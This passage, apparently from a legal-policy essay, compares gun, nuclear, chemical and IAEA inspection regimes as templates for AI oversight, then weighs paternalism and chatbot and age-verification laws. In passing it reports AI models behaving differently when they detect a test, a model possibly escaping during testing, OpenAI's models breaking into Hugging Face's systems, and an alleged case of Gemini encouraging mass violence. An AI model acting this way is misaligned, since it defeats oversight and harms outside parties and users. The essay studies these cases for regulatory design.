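- to pursue a criminal investigation of someone else, or to find out what happened to a particular gun

ATF's *§ 478.23 Right of entry and examination* lets officers inspecting a dealer seize only records that are material evidence of a violation, and requires them to give the dealer copies.

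A gun dealer who has just passed a routine inspection knows that the shop cannot be routinely inspected again for a year. The exception for traced guns partly makes up for this, because a shop whose guns keep turning up at crime scenes can expect more visits. An AI law could likewise allow one routine visit a year and extra visits when a usage log looks wrong or a model causes an incident. Dealers must also report a stolen gun within 48 hours, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report stolen weights.

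Gun dealers have strong protection when officials refuse or revoke a licence. The government must decide an application within 60 days, and must approve it if the applicant meets the listed conditions. A dealer facing revocation can demand a hearing and keep trading until the hearing ends. A federal court can then decide the case afresh and hear new evidence. If a jury acquits a dealer of a crime, the government cannot revoke the licence on the same facts.

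A developer would get much weaker court review under the FRONTIER Act than a gun dealer gets, because a court could overturn a final order only on limited grounds. Some difference is justified, since a gun shop that stays open for another month adds little to the national supply of guns, while a dangerous model could reach millions of users in that time. That is a reason to suspend a model immediately, but it does not explain why the later court review should be weaker.

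### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants face the most intrusive inspections of the five regimes. Under *§ 50.70* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator must give the NRC's inspectors a rent-free office of about 250 square feet on the site, where nobody can see or hear them work. Once they have passed the security and radiation checks, inspectors get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, and plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (Davis 1979), a staff paper, proposed the office and immediate access, and the commission adopted both that August.

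The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rather than a court, decides how much inspection nuclear plants need. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the commission voted on 25 March 2026 for changes that, together with earlier and planned ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. Two resident inspectors will stay at each plant. The agency cites 25 years of improving safety performance, but it was also acting on a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that security inspections are being cut by 50 per cent, and that staff can make most future changes without a commission vote, sometimes through notes that the agency does not publish. New types of reactor may not need resident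 inspectors.

Congress requires the NRC to test each nuclear plant's guards with a mock attack at least every three years. A similar test would suit AI companies, since a staged attempt to steal model weights would reveal more about their security than a review of their paperwork.

When the NRC revokes a licence, it can immediately retake the nuclear material. If the matter is of "extreme importance" to national security or public health, 42 U.S.C. § 2236 lets the commission enter a plant and run it before going through the usual procedure. Section 2138 grants similar powers once Congress declares a war or national emergency. Owners get compensation in both cases, as the Kimball Laundry did. None of the four AI bills would let officials immediately take over and operate a data centre.

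### Toxic chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. It lets international inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories, because many chemicals with peaceful uses can also be made into weapons. Schedule 1 of the treaty lists the most dangerous substances, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers many of the ingredients for weapons, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

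Under the implementing law Congress passed in 1998, officials must first ask the factory owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". They then need an administrative warrant under section 6725 of title 22 in the U.S. Code. Their sworn statement must list the areas and documents they want to search, the dates, and how inspectors chose the site. Inspectors must choose Schedule 3 factories at random, weighted by geography and by what they know about the sites. Factories in Schedules 2 and 3 get at most one routine inspection a year. Schedule 3 plants and plants that make unlisted organic chemicals get at most 20 a year across the whole country. The number for Schedule 1 sites depends on risk.

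If another country accuses an American factory of violating the Convention and requests a "challenge" inspection, the inspection requires a criminal warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause. The president can also refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention gives governments no such right. That exception weakens the Convention, since other governments could claim it too. It has mattered little in practice, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

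Under 22 U.S.C. § 6723, an FBI agent also accompanies every treaty inspection, but staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not attend. Excluding them stops those agencies from using the inspection to look for unrelated violations. In *Deutsche Bahn*, the EU's Court of Justice imposed a similar limit only after officials had searched. The American law also bars inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories.

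### How managed access works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which the United States has applied since 2009, its inspectors can also ask to see places where a country has declared no such material. The U.S. procedure (22 U.S.C. § 8123) resembles the one for chemicals. Officials ask for consent and then apply for an administrative warrant, which can rest on either specific evidence or a general plan with neutral criteria. When the IAEA needs access within two hours, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment allows. Like the chemical law, 22 U.S.C. § 8122 excludes research, pricing and patent data from inspection.

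Companies worry that foreign inspectors will learn their designs. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a country can ask for managed access, meaning arrangements that protect commercial secrets or sensitive nuclear information. The arrangements must still let the IAEA get credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

Suppose a company makes aircraft parts on a machine it designed itself, and the IAEA wants to know whether the workshop also handles uranium. The visit might go like this:

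1. The inspectors explain which question they need to answer.
2. The company covers its machine, locks away papers and switches off screens.
3. The inspectors choose the rooms, so the company cannot steer them to harmless ones.
4. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory looks for uranium particles.
5. If the company keeps one room closed, it must offer another way to settle the question, such as letting a single inspector look in from the doorway.

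The inspectors learn whether there is uranium in the workshop but not how the machine works. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention listed similar techniques for challenge inspections, including letting inspectors open a random share of the buildings. If 10 of 100 buildings held forbidden work and inspectors opened 20 at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one without seeing the other 80 buildings.

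The same method could work in the example data centre. Its 30,000 chips would fill 3,750 servers at eight chips each. If a developer hid an unlicensed run on a tenth of the servers, inspectors who checked 40 at random would have a more than 98 per cent chance of picking at least one of those servers. Finding evidence on it would be harder, because the traces of a run could vanish before the inspectors reached the server, whereas uranium particles can stay on a surface for years. Managed access to a data centre would therefore need logs that were made before the inspectors arrived and that the developer could not alter.

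An AI company would also lack a protection that the aircraft company has. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the American official leading the escorts decides whether an IAEA request fits the Additional Protocol, so the government protects American companies against foreign inspectors. In a domestic AI inspection, the government is the inspector, so a judge or another neutral person would have to settle disputes over what inspectors may request.

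### Limits that legislators wrote

Congress wrote the warrant procedures for chemicals and safeguards after *Barlow's*, and would probably have left them out without that ruling. But courts did not set the annual limit on visits to gun dealers, the national limit of 20 chemical inspections or the list of business data that inspectors may not read. In *Biswell*, the Supreme Court accepted unlimited visits to gun dealers 14 years before Congress restricted them. A court applying a least-restrictive-means test would have asked whether ATF could have checked dealers' records by post.

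Some provisions in the statutes limit how inspections are carried out. The number of American escorts on an international inspection must be the minimum necessary, and Schedule 1 factories may be inspected no more often than their risk reasonably requires. Neither rule requires officials to prove that inspection is the least intrusive method available.

A numerical limit set by statute, such as one inspection of a gun dealer per year, is easier to follow than a balancing test, but legislators can change it. According to amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress rewrote the annual limit for gun dealers in 1994 and added the exception for traced guns. In 2011 it made food easier to detain by requiring only "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded, instead of credible evidence of a serious health threat. AI companies that want similar limits will have to persuade Congress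 to enact them and then to keep them.

### Aircraft, medicines and reactors as models for AI

Mark and Scher suggest three existing agencies as examples for a law requiring approval of AI models. The Federal Aviation Administration first approves an aircraft's design and then approves the factory that makes copies of it. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a medicine in stages, from laboratory tests through human trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required both a construction permit and an operating licence, and it makes builders include safety features from the start. They argue that the AI equivalents would be keeping a system off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights out.

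Aviation-style regulation fits best where AI is easiest to control. Every copy of a model is identical, so a regulator would hardly need the FAA's second approval. But once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, even after a regulator has approved the model. Aviation regulators also know much more about what causes accidents than AI regulators do. Engineers must show that a wing can carry one and a half times the heaviest load they expect in service, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will deceive its users.

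Mark and Scher note that Congress created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and they warn that waiting for a comparable AI disaster could be fatal. They may be right about the danger, but much of what is known about flight safety comes from investigating crashes, so an AI regulator that acted before any disaster would have to write its standards knowing far less.

The FDA is a better precedent for dealing with uncertainty. It can approve a drug without knowing exactly how the drug works, because trials show whether patients get better or worse. Staged review would also let officials stop an AI model early, before the developer has spent its full budget on it. However, the FDA approves a drug for a stated use and dose, while a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Seizure would work badly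 too, because officials could not be sure of getting every copy of a model, whereas the FDA can destroy a whole contaminated batch of a drug.

Nuclear plants and frontier data centres are both large, expensive and few, so a government could afford to station inspectors in each. But a reactor has one operator and one main purpose, while a cloud data centre may hold the data of thousands of customers. The NRC's rule that inspectors get the same access as employees would protect some of this data, because a cloud provider's own staff cannot read files that customers have encrypted. The most important difference is that a reactor accident starts at the reactor, where an inspector may notice a failing pump, while a stolen model can do harm from any other building with enough chips.

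### Could an AI agency copy nuclear safeguards?

The most ambitious proposal is an international agency modelled on the IAEA. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the agency would develop safeguards, check that countries followed them and help share AI's benefits. Under a linked treaty, only countries that complied could import advanced chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar bargain, offering countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons.

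Belfield argues that frontier AI would in some ways be easier to control than nuclear technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list, whereas many steps in making AI chips are each performed by only one to three companies. He expects regulators to deal with five to ten large developers. At first, auditors would receive anonymised usage reports. Under one proposal he describes, random chips would receive coded challenges, and a chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was working on, which would address much of the worry about customers' data.

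His proposal depends on the assumption that developers will keep needing more computation to build better models. He concedes that the case for the agency would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. The IAEA has for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but no compute threshold could stay useful for that long.

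Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The comparison holds for counting and tracking, but not for telling harmless use from dangerous use. Inspectors can distinguish uranium for power stations from uranium for bombs by measuring its enrichment, but a chip that models the weather is physically identical to one that trains a dangerous system. Seizing chips would also leave copied model weights in circulation, though they would be harder to run on a large scale.

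By the time governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they also agreed on what a nuclear bomb could do, because two had destroyed cities. They do not yet agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, so they have less reason to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that hold their citizens' data and perhaps government data.

The chemical treaty may be a better model for chips than nuclear safeguards, though fewer people propose it. Chemical factories, like data centres, mostly do harmless work and have commercial secrets. Congress therefore kept routine visits rare, required random selection and set a higher standard for searches based on an accusation. An AI law could likewise require an administrative warrant to count chips and a criminal one to read training data or weights. The limit of one visit a year would not work for AI without other checks, because a 39-day run in the example data centre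 would overlap with a single random inspection day only about one time in nine. Inspectors would depend on usage logs to catch the rest.

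## Does it matter whom the state is protecting?

Inspectors visit nuclear plants and chemical factories to protect the people nearby. Drug law also stops patients from taking medicines they want, even when they accept the risks. Many philosophers think the state needs a much better reason to protect people from their own choices than to protect them from other people. American courts mostly don't require a better reason, unless the state protects people by keeping information from them. The distinction matters little for AI inspections and shutdown orders, which officials justify by the danger to others, but it matters much more for rules about what adults may ask a chatbot.

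Paternalism means restricting people for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adds two conditions, that the person has not consented and that the benefit to that person is the only reason for interfering. A soft paternalist would interfere only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, while a hard paternalist would sometimes overrule an informed, voluntary choice.

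A law may restrict some people to protect others. A seat-belt law restricts the drivers it protects, but a ban on making cigarettes would restrict manufacturers to protect smokers. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin calls the cigarette ban "impure" paternalism. The ban resembles a rule against pollution, which also restricts manufacturers to protect others, except that smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking. Most AI rules that protect users are impure in this sense, because they restrict developers.

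### Mill on the sale of poisons

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. In his example, an officer who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, and has no time to warn him, may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, and the man knows the risk, the officer may warn him but not stop him.

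Poisons were a harder case because people bought them for useful purposes as well as for murder. Mill would have banned a poison used only for murder. For other poisons, he accepted two measures that protect different people. The state could require sellers to label the bottle, which protects the buyer, who "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. It could also require them to record the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This register protects the buyer's possible victims by making it hard for a poisoner to escape detection. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because it would always make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

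In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a register of this kind, under which cloud providers would report foreign customers' large training runs. Mill's argument supports such records, but his preference for them over prior approval depends on courts being able to punish the harm afterwards. A register does little to stop a buyer who is willing to die, and nothing to stop a model from escaping during a test.

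### Dworkin's argument and its critics

Dworkin thought Mill had proved less than he claimed. If the state should leave adults alone because they know their own interests best, it may interfere when they plainly don't. If it should leave them alone because choosing is valuable in itself, it may stop choices that would destroy their ability to choose later. Mill himself thought no court should enforce a contract to become a slave. Dworkin's own argument runs as follows:

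1. People know that they sometimes act irrationally, lack willpower or misjudge danger.
2. Rational people would therefore agree in advance to some protection against their own mistakes, much as they buy insurance.
3. They would agree to it for certain decisions, mainly those that are dangerous and irreversible, that people make under extreme pressure, or whose risks people don't grasp.
4. Lawmakers can be ignorant, malicious or stupid, so rational people would also limit lawmakers' power.
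5. The state must therefore prove what the harm is and how likely it is. If it could achieve its aim without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience.

The second premise is the weakest. Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, but nobody has actually agreed to Dworkin's insurance policy. Dworkin admits that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a dispute about values. His own example has this problem. He imagines a man who knows the injury statistics and still finds fastening a seat belt too much trouble, and he calls the man irrational after assuming that his aims in life are average, though the man might just hate seat belts. Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on paternalism* describe the same difficulty in classifying people's beliefs as irrational, especially religious ones.

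Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, objected to weighing people's choices against their welfare. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) defended a competent adult's sovereignty over choices that concern only that adult. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* quotes his view that sovereignty is "an all or nothing concept", so even a tiny restriction that prevents a terrible injury is wrong. Arneson (1980) reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* that Feinberg let the state stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially involuntary, or temporarily while it finds out whether it is. This avoids Dworkin's guesses about rationality, but the state must still decide what counts as voluntary. A government that counted every unhappy person's choices as involuntary could do almost anything a hard paternalist would.

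Dworkin's burden of proof also raises a practical problem. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Paternalism*, the state would have to prove that the person it restricts is acting irrationally and taking a substantial risk. But a law applies to millions of people whom nobody has examined, and Dworkin concedes that only some smokers want help quitting.

Finally, his rule on alternatives sets no limit on cost, so a government might have to spend any sum to spare drivers the trouble of wearing a seat belt. It also covers only alternatives that restrict nobody, so strictly speaking officials cannot use it to choose between a mild restriction and a severe one. The American law professor Thaddeus Pope fills that gap in his conditions for hard paternalism. Officials would need strong evidence of significant harm and a measure that is likely to work, restricts no more than necessary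 and prevents more harm than it causes. The last two conditions closely resemble the necessity and balancing steps of proportionality.

### American courts tolerate paternalism except in speech

American constitutional law has no general rule against paternalism. Motorcyclists have argued since the 1960s that a rider without a helmet endangers nobody else. Judges in Michigan and Illinois agreed in 1968 and 1969, but most courts upheld helmet laws, often reasoning that the laws also protected other people. Dworkin quotes the Rhode Island Supreme Court's worry that injured riders might become "public charges". In *Simon v. Sargent* (1972), a federal court in Massachusetts similarly reasoned that society has to pick up the injured rider and pay for his care, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed without a full opinion. Dworkin calls the Rhode Island reasoning very dubious, and he is right, since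 it would also justify a ban on skiing.

In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), cancer patients wanted Laetrile, a supposed remedy that the FDA had not approved. The lower court had held that the law's safety and effectiveness standards had no meaning for terminally ill patients. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because Congress had made no exception for them. It ruled only on the statute, but the Tenth Circuit rejected the patients' constitutional claim the next year.

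*Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007) came closest to a pure test of this question. Abigail Burroughs had died of cancer at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs, and her father founded a group that sought access to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. The patients were well-informed adults with no other options. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them, eight to two. It found no right to such drugs in the nation's history and traditions, so it applied rational-basis review and held that protecting patients from unproven drugs was reason enough for the restriction. The Right to Try Act gave many such patients a route to these drugs in 2018.

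The Supreme Court has been much less tolerant when the state protects people by limiting what they hear. Virginia banned pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices, partly for fear that customers would leave careful pharmacists for cheaper ones. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court called this approach "highly paternalistic" and struck down the ban. In *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), it struck down a ban on advertising liquor prices, and Justice John Paul Stevens warned against rules that "keep people in the dark" for their own good. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), it struck down a rule that let pharmacists mix medicines without FDA approval only if they did not advertise particular ones. Five justices rejected the fear that patients would make bad decisions with truthful information. In *Sorrell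 v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court used the same reasoning to strike down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of prescription records in marketing to doctors.

A state may therefore bar adults from buying a medicine, but it will struggle to justify a law that keeps them from learning its price. In *44 Liquormart*, Stevens proposed alternatives to a ban on advertising liquor prices, including higher taxes and limits on how much people could buy. These restrict drinkers more than the advertising ban did, and they counted as milder only because they restricted no speech.

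### Cannabis and assisted suicide

German courts test paternalistic laws for proportionality, and have used that test to distinguish harm to oneself from harm to others. In its 1994 *Cannabis* decision, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis and rejected a right to intoxication. It accepted the legislature's aims of protecting public health, especially young people's, and fighting organised crime. But it required prosecutors generally to drop cases involving small amounts for occasional personal use that endangered nobody else.

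The same court went much further in 2020. It held that people have a right to decide to end their lives, whether or not they are ill, and it struck down a law against offering assisted suicide as a regular service because the law left them almost no practical way to use that right. The state may still protect people from pressure, for example by requiring counselling or a waiting period. Feinberg would have approved of the ruling, and Dworkin had suggested a waiting period in 1972.

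In *R. v. Malmo-Levine* (2003), Canada's Supreme Court rejected Mill's harm principle as a constitutional limit on criminal law, holding that an act need not harm others to be made a crime. The case concerned a cannabis activist and a man caught with half a gram. Six of nine judges upheld the ban on possession, noting that cannabis also endangered vulnerable users and anyone on the road with an intoxicated driver. Parliament legalised cannabis in 2018.

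### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Inspections and shutdown orders aimed at weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control protect people who have not consented to the risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, neither OpenAI nor its customers could have accepted the risk on Hugging Face's behalf. An AI company that objects to such an order therefore gets little help from Mill, Dworkin or Feinberg, because all three accept coercion to prevent harm to others. Dworkin's rule about alternatives applies only to paternalistic laws.

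Mill thought the state's power to prevent crime was far easier to abuse than its power to punish it, because almost any freedom could help somebody commit an offence. A model that can write code or explain chemistry could also help somebody commit one. A government that justifies restrictions by citing danger to others should still have to show that the danger is real.

### What may adults ask a chatbot?

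The objection applies much more strongly to rules that protect adults from their own conversations. Suppose a law stopped chatbots from discussing extreme fasting with adults. The information is in libraries, the adult wants it, and the main risk is to the person who asks. On Feinberg's view, the law would be wrong unless the user's choice was involuntary. On Dworkin's view, the state would have to try a warning first. If a court treated the chatbot's answers as speech, the state would also have to overcome the reasoning in *Western States*.

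A rule against deceiving users differs from a paternalistic rule because nobody consents to being deceived. Dworkin does not count truth-in-advertising laws as paternalism. New York's first law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours. Operators must also have a protocol to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. California imposes a similar duty for all users, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

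Software has to examine adults' conversations to detect signs of distress. Offering a crisis line is easy to defend because it gives information and leaves the choice open. Reporting to the police every adult who mentions despair would be much harder to defend, and people who feared being reported might stop confiding in anyone. A statute that compelled companies to search private chats and pass the results to officials might also make those companies government agents under the Fourth Amendment, like a cloud provider forced to read customers' files.

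States have a better argument for regulating how companies design chatbots. Mill thought that sellers of strong drink had an interest in promoting drunkenness, and that this justified "imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees" on them. A company that earns more when lonely people talk for longer has a similar interest. That supports a ban on chatbots that pressure users to stay, but not a limit on the subjects users may raise. A milder measure could be a default that users can change, such as keeping an app's memory of personal matters off until an adult turns it on.

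Even warnings, Mill's preferred measure, face legal challenges. New York requires social media platforms with features such as infinite scrolling to show a health warning when users sign on and again after hours of use. The trade group NetChoice sued on 13 November 2026. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls the warnings state-scripted messages that turn websites into mouthpieces. The News International's *Tech groups sue New York over mandatory social media warning labels* reports that users cannot bypass them and that a federal court has blocked a nearly identical Colorado law. A single notice would have a better chance in court because, like the label on a poison bottle, it would not interrupt people every few hours.

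### Children and age checks

Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and Dworkin thought parents could restrict a child who would later see that they were right. Legislators have moved fastest to protect children. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children, including several who died by suicide. It also reports that technology companies helped draft many of the state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

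Two large states have passed stricter laws. California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that for apps, the operating system will usually supply an age bracket. For websites, the draft rules allow face scans, identity documents or cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age. Most duties start on 1 July 2027.

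New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation. For minors, it forbids flattery, expressions of personal opinion and the use of personal information more than twelve hours old. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies the same restrictions to adults who do not prove their age. Operators must offer at least one way to prove age that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and must normally delete the data collected for the check.

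| Measure | Age check | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, Adam's Law | Check everyone, or protect everyone as a minor | Signed; most duties from July 2027 |
| New York, S. 9051-B | Required before an adult gets the full version | Signed; in force from January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2026 chatbot law | Age estimation for public conversational AI | Enacted; rules in draft |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Required; bans AI companions for minors | Cleared a Senate committee in April; not law |

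Restricting adults who have not verified their age is not paternalistic toward them, because the state is trying to protect children. The Texas law in *Paxton* also burdens adults for the sake of children, but it applies only to pornographic websites. FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors and said that states have no "free-floating power" to decide which ideas children may encounter.

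Courts are divided on similar laws for social media. National Law Review's *Indiana Social Media Law Faces First Amendment Challenge* lists six states, including Ohio, whose laws judges have blocked. But Masnick and Gellis report in *netchoice* that the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in June 2026. Rules against encouraging self-harm should survive more easily than New York's ban on flattery, a term the statute does not define.

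New York may ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". If a company had trained its main model partly on unlawfully obtained children's chats, a judge could in principle order the whole model destroyed, even though civil fines are capped at $25,000 per violation. Deleting the data and retraining the part of the system that learned from it would often protect children equally well, and courts should ask for that first.

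Congress may not settle the matter soon. The House passed a children's online safety package in June, but it differs from the Senate's bill. One senator blocked the Senate bill before the November elections, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would leave state protections for minors in place.

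### When a user accepts a risk that others share

Some adults accept a danger that also affects other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man wants a chatbot's help to grow dangerous bacteria in his kitchen. He accepts a 1 in 100 chance of infecting himself, but each of his 200 neighbours also faces a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of infections is 0.01 for him and 0.02 among the neighbours. His consent covers only his own risk, so the state should leave that risk out and ask whether the rest justifies the restriction. Here it probably does. For a motorcyclist without a helmet, little would remain to count except hospital bills.

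Real conversations are harder to sort into those that endanger the user and those that endanger others. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. His family's lawsuit alleges that Gemini also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that its models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. If the allegations are true, the danger to strangers alone would have justified intervention, and his state of mind gave a soft paternalist a separate reason to intervene. Mill would have let the state place special restrictions on someone who had already been violent when drunk, while leaving other drinkers alone. Companies could likewise escalate a conversation when a user threatens other people, without treating every sad or angry adult as a suspect.

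### A licence with two purposes

A licensing law could protect both the public and users. Pomona College notes that some impure paternalistic laws can also be justified on grounds that would hold even if paternalism were always wrong. An American court using rational-basis review would need only one such reason to uphold the whole licence. That test is too lenient when the reason supports only some of the conditions, because officials could then refuse a safe model for failing a condition that protects only its adult users.

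| Licence condition | Whom it protects | Defensible without paternalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage of model weights | The public | Yes |
| Refusing to help make a pathogen | The public | Yes |
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | Users, from deception | Yes |
| Refusing to discuss extreme fasting with adults | The adult who asks | No; a warning should come first |
| Limiting adults to two hours a day | The adult who is talking | Only if the adult sets the limit |

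Legislators could avoid much of the problem by putting the last two conditions in a separate consumer law and requiring officials to name the condition behind any refusal. A developer could then challenge that condition without attacking the rules on pathogens, and the rest of the licence would stay in force if a court struck the condition down.
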